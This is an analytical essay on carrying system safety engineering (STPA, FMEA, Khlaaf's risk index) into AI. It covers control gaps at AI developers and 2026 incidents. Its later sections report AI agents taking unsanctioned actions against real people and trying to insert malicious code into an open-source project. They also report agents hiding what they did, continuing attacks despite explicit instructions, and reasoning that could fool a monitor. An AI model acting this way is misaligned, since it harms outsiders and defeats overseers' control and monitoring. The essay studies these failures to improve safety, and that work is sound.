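Heidy Khlaaf, a system safety engineer, recommends STPA for AI, and several research groups have tried it. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani and Shelby (2022) report interviews with 30 industry practitioners about how they managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The practitioners also gave their first reactions to STPA and to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that lists the ways each part or step could fail and rates the risk of each. Rismani and Shelby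 found existing practice disjointed and concluded that either method could give it structure. The practitioners found both methods plausible, but their first reactions don't show that the methods reduce harm.

Rismani and other colleagues then applied both methods to the development of text-to-image models in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). FMEA concentrates on particular points of failure, whereas STPA traces control and feedback among the people and technology involved. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA's steps into a guideline called PHASE, which adds considerations specific to AI, including that nobody can fully inspect how a model works or be certain what it can do. The study found that analysts could use PHASE to detect sources of harm in the development and operation of AI systems.

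In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) turned the results of a hazard analysis into rules that software can enforce. In their example, an agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, then reveals the treatment in its email to colleagues. The researchers derived two requirements from the losses that users and colleagues would want to avoid. Emails must not contain private information without the user's authorization, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending whenever it changes an event.

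A language model might follow such requirements most of the time. Doshi and colleagues want a guarantee, so they propose a separate program that checks each of the agent's commands before it takes effect. This program would block some commands, require others, allow safe ones automatically and ask the user about doubtful cases. It would depend on labels that indicate, for example, whether an event's title is private.

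They tested the idea on a formal model, using software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. This is a proof about a small model, not a test of a working agent, and it holds only if the labels are right. Their version of STPA is shorter than Leveson and Thomas's because it goes from losses to harmful behaviour without working through the four types of unsafe control action. They recommend building agents for one narrow task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. They also say that some high-stakes settings may be unsuitable for any agent.

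In June 2026 Aurelio Carlucci and three colleagues applied the approach to a whole company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They analysed a generic developer of advanced AI that uses its own models internally, which they reconstructed from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other public documents and regulation. Their findings on governance came from STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA. In STECA, analysts read a description of a planned system and look for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback.

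They found about 50 gaps. The documents described four control actions without naming anyone to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on who has access to what
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarizing them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting incidents

The documents also named a controller with authority to temporarily expand a model's deployment before an audit, but none with authority to reduce it.

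These are gaps in the public record. Carlucci and colleagues say that companies may have assigned the responsibilities internally without disclosing it, and nobody has confirmed the findings inside a company. The company they analyze is a composite, so its gaps may not match those of any real developer. The missing names still matter to outsiders, because a regulator cannot check whether the right person receives the right feedback without knowing who that person is. This matters especially for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which correspond to legal obligations.

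### Weighing the method

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes of accidents that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, they say, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA identified the cause. This kind of test is good because the right answer is known in advance. But the handbook gives no figures, and for details it refers readers to presentations at workshops on STAMP and STPA at MIT, where the method originated. Finding more possible causes also does not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

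Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They argue that STPA makes such judgments visible, so others can check them. This is a reasonable defence, but Leveson and her coauthors had criticized Perrow for arbitrary classifications, and their own approach only reduces that problem. It does so because an STPA analyst makes specific claims about a specific system, which its engineers can dispute.

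Step 4 leaves the most to the analyst's judgment. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because beginners may get stuck and partly so reviewers can find missing scenarios.

STPA also yields no probabilities. Analysts assume the worst surrounding conditions and do not ask how likely those conditions are. They can rank their findings by how serious the losses would be, but not by how often to expect them. For advanced AI this may be an advantage, because any probability would be largely guesswork. Carlucci and colleagues point out that there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to calculate a rate, and that there is no agreed way to divide one into measurable steps. But without probabilities, STPA cannot settle Perrow's question of whether society should give up a technology.

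The work is also laborious, because analysts must check each command of each controller for four types of error in many circumstances, and each unsafe control action can have several causes. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, regard cost as the main obstacle to using STPA. This seems to conflict with Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA is cheaper than the alternatives, but both could be true if the alternatives are even more laborious.

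Tetteh and colleagues try to reduce the effort STPA takes by having language models draft the analysis. Their program creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of error. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the program listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist and write constraints too vague to test, so the researchers applied STPA to the tool itself and derived 29 rules for it.

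The researchers then had language models analyse the tool's design and counted how many of their 29 rules the models recovered. A pair of leading models recovered 26, and a weaker pair only 15. The quality of an automated analysis therefore depends heavily on the model, although agreement with the researchers' own rules is an indirect measure of quality. Omissions are also still possible despite the empty entries, because the language model draws up the control structure before the program creates them. If the model leaves out a controller, the program creates no entries for that controller's commands, so an expert still has to check the control structure.

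## How Khlaaf and others carry system safety into AI

Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) turns seven of Leveson's lessons into advice for people who build and govern AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Suppose developers adjust a crime-prediction model until it passes statistical tests of fairness. Police who already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will still make more arrests there, and the developers may then retrain the model on those arrest records. Dobbe would treat police practices as part of the system, because changes to the model alone cannot remove this bias.

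Dobbe also applies Leveson's search for missing safety constraints to a car accident. In 2016 a Tesla with its Autopilot feature on failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the driver died. US investigators found that the car could not recognize a truck crossing its path, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the maker of such a car must either enable it to detect crossing trucks or restrict the feature to places where its errors cannot create a hazard.

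Leveson also holds that operator error is a product of the operator's environment. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers.

Dobbe does not expect these lessons to transfer easily. AI systems are so flexible that engineers struggle to write down what a system must never do, and a team that tries may discover that it should not use AI for the task.

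### Why Khlaaf separates alignment from safety

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have adopted the terms of safety engineering without keeping their meanings. Her main example is alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. She classes alignment as a system requirement, a statement of what a system should do to satisfy its stakeholders. A safety engineer asks what harm could follow if the system fails to meet that requirement, and also what harm could follow even if it succeeds.

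Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that more accurate classification can perfect automated surveillance. The software then does exactly what its owner intended, but the people under surveillance are worse off.

Khlaaf thinks confusing alignment with safety lets developers "abdicate safety" by showing only that a system does what they meant it to do. Even if alignment includes respect for bystanders, she argues, it doesn't guarantee safety, because a complex system with good specifications can still fail in unknown ways and cause harm. For example, the scheduling agent that told Bob about a clinic appointment had no harmful goal but was wrong about what Bob could already see.

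### Methods borrowed from hardware and security

The practitioners in Rismani and Shelby's study found failure mode and effects analysis plausible for AI. Khlaaf considers it unsuitable because engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random. Engineers can measure a circuit's average lifespan and calculate how often to expect a failure. Software failures are systematic, so the same fault causes the same failure whenever the triggering conditions return, until someone changes the design. If a skin-cancer classifier misses tumours on dark skin because its training images showed little dark skin, a second copy will miss the same tumours. Her criticism applies mainly to failure rates and to interactions between parts. A team can still usefully list the ways a step might go wrong without putting a number on each.

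She objects to security methods because they protect a system from its surroundings, whereas safety engineering aims to stop the system from harming what is around it. Threat modelling, in which analysts work out how an adversary might attack, can therefore miss harm that the system does to outsiders when nobody is attacking it. She also objects to the AI industry's use of the term "red teaming", which in security means staging an attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which she would call boundary testing or stress testing.

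Khlaaf would keep threat modelling as one part of a wider safety assessment, because an attacker can manipulate a model into causing harm.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf argues that without such a description nobody can assess a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses and each has its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. A company using one model in both medicine and law would need a separate assessment for each.

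She divides the domain into five categories, and applies them to an image classifier that looks for skin cancer.

| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | The people who use, build, supervise or supply data for the system, and those it makes judgments about | End user |
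| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the data or the interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Attributes such as age, disability, race and religion | Race |
| Assets | What the organization must protect, such as data, computing power and money | Data |

The hazard in this entry is training data that do not properly represent some groups of people. It becomes dangerous when someone uses the classifier on a patient who is not white, because the classifier is then more likely to miss a cancer or label it benign.

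Khlaaf gives the hazard a risk index of 2B. The number stands for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (the mildest), and the letter for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The 2 means "critical", which includes serious errors that affect many people and discrimination that may cause physical or mental harm. The B means "probable". A team uses the index to decide which hazards to control first. The team then proposes ways to reduce each risk, turns them into safety requirements and scores the hazards again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains.

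The example stops before that stage, but the developers might next add images of darker skin and test the classifier again. If it then missed cancers only occasionally, the index would fall to 2C. The severity rating would stay at 2 because a missed cancer would be as serious as before.

The score still depends on judgment. Khlaaf's category 1 includes death, and undetected skin cancer can kill, so another assessor could defend 1B. Leveson would probably define the hazard differently, as a patient with cancer going without further examination because of a false all-clear. That definition directs attention to what happens in the clinic, such as whether a doctor also examines the patient and whether a negative result cancels a biopsy.

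### Scoring what nobody can measure

Khlaaf adapts her index from the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E. The index scores severity against probability, whereas Leveson prefers to communicate risk in other ways. Dobbe lists among Leveson's lessons that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety. He adds that developers train most AI models to make good outputs more probable, so training can make unsafe outputs rarer but cannot rule them out.

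Dobbe proposes that designers write down the conditions for safe control: the controller's goals and constraints, the actions it can take, what it can observe, and its model of the process. He applies this to a Dutch scandal in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. If the designers had included the effect of a false accusation on a family's finances and health, he argues, they would have seen the need for constraints against unjustified accusations, including a proper way to contest them. They could have seen this without knowing how often false accusations would occur.

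Khlaaf's index needs estimates of how likely failures are, but she calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem and leaves estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper. The B in her example is therefore only an illustration. Her break with Leveson is partial. She calls STPA "additionally necessary" for analysing behaviour that arises from interactions, and she cites a 2019 paper by Leveson on using STPA to improve this kind of risk matrix.

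The missing probabilities matter more for some systems than for others. Doctors can run a skin-cancer classifier on images with known diagnoses and count the misses for each skin tone, but nobody has a comparable sample of everything a general-purpose agent might do. The index is therefore most useful where the operational design domain is narrow, which supports Khlaaf's insistence on defining that domain first.

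### How much designers control

In 2009 Leveson and colleagues argued that risk depends on a system's design. Machine learning weakens this argument, because engineers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf makes this point herself, and adds that several ways of gaining confidence in ordinary software, such as proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, had no ready equivalent for trained models when she wrote.

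Designers still control much of what surrounds the model, including its permissions and the checks on its commands. Dobbe says engineers should expect models to fail and should scrutinize most closely the safeguards that take over when they do. Doshi and colleagues' separate program for blocking an agent's unsafe commands is one such safeguard. This reply is convincing only for safeguards that work whatever the model does, such as a network that cannot reach the outside world. It does not cover a reviewer who relies on the model's own account of its actions.

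Khlaaf would also extend verification to the history of the training data. This is less certain to help because, as Kroll and colleagues note, little research has examined whether documenting datasets and models makes systems safer.

General-purpose agents raise a second difficulty, because they have no fixed domain. Khlaaf proposes assessing each application separately, but even one application is a large task. Choosing one item from each of her lists of agents, vectors, protected characteristics and assets gives more than 36,000 combinations. She asks assessors to go through every category and subcategory and consider how they interact. In practice they would have to pass over most combinations quickly and could miss a hazard.

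An agent also chooses its own steps toward a goal, so it may leave the domain the assessors had in mind. Developers can enforce the domain, for example by blocking every network address that the task does not require. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, and Perrow's critics faced a similar tradeoff when they proposed simpler, more loosely coupled plants.

### The July 2026 incident

Many alignment researchers think this approach overlooks the danger that a model may pursue aims nobody gave it. Wright (2026) reports a recent version of this view in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, which covers a United Nations scientific panel's study of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Wright, the attack showed that agents given a seemingly harmless task can set dangerous sub-goals of their own and try to hide what they did.

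An engineer using STPA could treat such a model as a controller that makes flawed decisions. But a controller that hides its actions also corrupts the feedback that the other controllers depend on. Analysts would then have to assume an intelligent adversary inside the system, which blurs Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security.

A different incident that month lets us compare the two views. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks, so conditions differed from public use. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious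 code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

Khlaaf's 2023 paper predates the incident, so this comparison is an inference from her argument. AISI intended the agents' domain to be a simulated network, but the open internet connection gave them a much larger one. The missing safety constraint was that an agent's actions must affect only machines in the exercise. AISI relied partly on the models to respect that limit. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. This is close to the mistake Khlaaf describes, in which alignment takes the place of a safety measure.

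Other causes also lay outside the model. AISI had misconfigured some tasks, which made them falsely appear to the agent to be impossible within the intended limits. AISI had also judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not review that judgment quickly enough as models improved. This resembles the gradual migration towards risk that Leveson describes. The changes that followed include tighter network controls and monitoring during tests, neither of which requires retraining a model.

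The results also depended on the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. The difference could reflect ability as well as alignment, since a weaker model might not get far enough to attempt an attack. Either way, no one could have predicted the difference from a description of the test environment alone.

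An analyst using STAMP might suspect a faulty process model, because Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the episode with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every replay with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

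Better information was therefore not enough, and an instruction reduced the attacks but did not stop them. Järviniemi and colleagues saw a gap between what the models said and what they did in six of the seven they compared. They suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, although they did not test this.

AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it is given. By that definition, alignment failed in this incident. But the incident is not clear evidence that the model had independent aims, because AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task and that deception was a by-product.

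Alignment failures can also weaken the safeguards around a model. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI discovered its own incident when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. That monitoring did not depend on the model's reasoning, but it detected the behaviour up to three days after it began. The evidence supports Khlaaf's view of where to put the main protection. It also supports the alignment researchers' argument for why that protection must not rely on the model's explanations.

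### Using Perrow and high reliability research together

Kroll and colleagues use system safety as their framework but also draw on both theories that Leveson and colleagues rejected. They take Perrow's idea that failure is a normal possibility in a complex system. They also adopt practices from high reliability research, such as valuing maintenance and investigating failures without making individual blame the main remedy.

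The combination is uneasy because they argue that organizations often knew about the dangers before famous disasters and did not act, whereas Perrow's normal accidents involve interactions that nobody foresaw. They also use Chernobyl as an example of correctly working parts producing a disaster, although Perrow classed it as a preventable accident.

They agree with Leveson that an added safety control can reduce risk, rather than only add complexity, if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still. They leave open whether STAMP needs changes for AI, whose behaviour developers specify through examples rather than step by step. They also warn that people may mistake a system that passes a STAMP analysis for a safe one.

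Kroll and colleagues draw their evidence that organizations can manage complex software from site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its practitioners agree in advance on an "error budget". For example, a service that promises to be available 99.9 percent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and if it exceeds that, the company may delay new features. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this means accepting "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineers try to avoid defined losses entirely. The precedent is still useful because managers commit themselves before commercial pressure arises. Managers have a business reason to keep a service running but may have none to prevent harm to outsiders, so Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation will sometimes have to provide one.

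They reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because these draw attention away from how people, organizations and software interact in real systems. Khlaaf has taken a similar position since becoming chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry. According to the institute's *Press* page, she distinguished in *WIRED* in November 2026 between real safety concerns and unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed to established risk assessment methods.

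Their criticism is fair when someone discusses a model's dangers without saying where it runs or what it can reach. But system safety does not require analysts to exclude catastrophic loss of control, which Carlucci and his coauthors made the subject of their analysis. Kroll and colleagues themselves say the definition of losses should be open to democratic discussion, so people who fear losing control of AI can ask analysts to include it.
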